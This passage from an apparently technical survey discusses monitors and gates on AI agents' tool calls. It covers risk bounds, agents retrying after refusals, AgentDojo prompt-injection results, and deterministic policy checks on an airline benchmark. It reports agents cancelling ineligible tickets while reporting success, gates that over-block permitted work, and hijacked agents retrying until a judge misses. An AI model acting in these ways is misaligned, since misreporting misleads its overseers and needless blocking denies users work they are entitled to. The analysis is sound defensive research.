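However, the tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that file A contains, which raises that risk from 0.09 to 0.1. The redaction may also fail only when file B is harmless, so the two risks never overlap and the worst case is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A gate that blocks at 30% would therefore stop the email if it used the worst case but allow it if it assumed independence. The danger of assuming independence is clearer when redaction is repeated. Under independence, running the tool twice lowers the failure rate from 10% to 1%, but a tool that misses an address once will probably miss it again.

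The exact worst case takes exponentially long to compute, so the system solves a simpler problem whose answer is never lower. In tests on shell commands and recorded agent runs with randomly generated probabilities and a risk limit of 20%, the system blocked every call whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit and no others. A method that assumed independence caught only 60% and 88% of these calls on the two benchmarks. The system took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average.

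These tests checked that the calculation was right and did not measure whether real data leaked. The bound can rise towards 100% over a long run that combines many files. It also depends on error rates measured on representative data, and it assumes that attackers cannot influence those rates. Text like Ray's claim of approval could therefore invalidate this bound as well as the calibration certificate.

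### What an agent does after a refusal

All these calculations treat the agent's calls as fixed. In practice, a refusal becomes part of the conversation, and the model's next proposed call depends on it.

Many monitors let the agent try again after a refusal. The monitor in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tells the agent to give up or revise the call, and *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, allows at most three proposals at each step. Retries help an honest agent correct a mistake, but they also give a hijacked agent more chances. If all three proposals are violations and the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 14.3%. *StepGuard* withholds the judge's reasoning from the agent, which gives an attacker less information to use.

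Ray measured the overall effect by running an agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, through 949 AgentDojo episodes with no gate and then with each of two gates.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

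The gate with the smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The other gate had no statistically significant effect on attacks across the benchmark.

In a second run of the 389 episodes from the other three areas, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that a block can divert an agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of the difference may be chance, because even without a gate the number of successful attacks in these episodes changed from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second.

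### Two assistants with the same record

An example from Ray shows why a company cannot predict these effects from recordings made without a gate. Two assistants, A and B, each make two calls per run. The first call is a violation half the time, and the judge gives every call the same score, whether or not it is a violation. If the gate allows the first call, the second is always compliant, so the two assistants' records without a gate are identical.

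Assistants A and B differ only in what they do after a refusal. A moves on to a harmless task, while B tries again, and its second attempt is a violation half the time.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Second call after a refusal | Always compliant | A violation half the time |
| Calls the gate must block to prevent every violation | The first | Both |
| Compliant calls blocked per run, on average | 0.5 | 1 |

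Preventing every violation costs twice as much with assistant B, but the company can't learn this from the judge's error rates or the recordings. It has to run the assistant with the gate switched on to find out.

A gate can also use information from its own refusals. In another two-step model, Ray calculated the best possible gates for a 5% risk of a violation. A gate that used the score of the call it had just refused blocked an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for a gate with a fixed threshold. The earlier score helped because it indicated whether the next attempt was likely to be a violation.

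### When refusals help an agent succeed

Refusals can also help an agent complete more tasks, as FORGE's did at its simulated airline help desk. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied why, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. An agent can cancel an ineligible ticket, receive no error and report success. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

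They added four checks in ordinary code, with no judge. The checks cover eligibility for cancellation, baggage allowances, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same when they repeated the experiment with three times as many runs.

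Most of the gain came from the 26 of 50 tasks where a check blocked something. Success in those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change in the other tasks was within the margin of error. Success with GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

Most of the benefit came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. It worked even when a customer lied about the booking, because it read the database instead of the conversation. The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals, so a check written in ordinary code can have a worse false-block problem than many judges. The system allows a call if a check crashes, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

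A correct refusal does not always lead the agent to complete the task. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Some of the gain may also come from the explanation that accompanies a refusal, an effect Reddy and colleagues did not test separately. *LEANGUARD* (2026) offers some evidence that explanations help. Its monitor checks calls against a policy written in Lean, and four of five models completed more tasks when refusals came with an explanation than when they did not. However, task success did not change significantly compared with having no monitor.

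A gate is likely to raise task success if the tools would otherwise silently carry out forbidden calls, those calls ruin the task, and the gate seldom blocks compliant calls. The agent must also be able to find another way to complete the task after a refusal. If the tools already refuse forbidden calls, a gate adds little. Reddy and colleagues tried checks on retail tasks with such tools, and success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a change within the margin of error. If a judge blocks many compliant calls, as in Ray's reruns, the agent will probably complete fewer tasks.

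### The verdict on the personal-data rule

A monitor that relies on a fallible judge cannot enforce the personal-data rule exactly. It can exactly enforce a stricter rule that bans all email to unapproved recipients, because this requires only the list of approved recipients. For this to work, the email service must check the list and send the message in one step.

If the company needs to write to unapproved recipients, it can allow fixed messages that a person has checked in advance, such as a notice of opening hours. It can also use labels to block free text once the assistant has received anything that might contain personal data, including the user's own request. Both restrictions are enforceable without a judge, but they block many harmless emails.

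For any other free text, the company has to accept some risk of a miss. Ray recommends that developers report the miss and false-block rates at the threshold they actually use, describe the calls used to measure those rates, and test the agent with the gate running.
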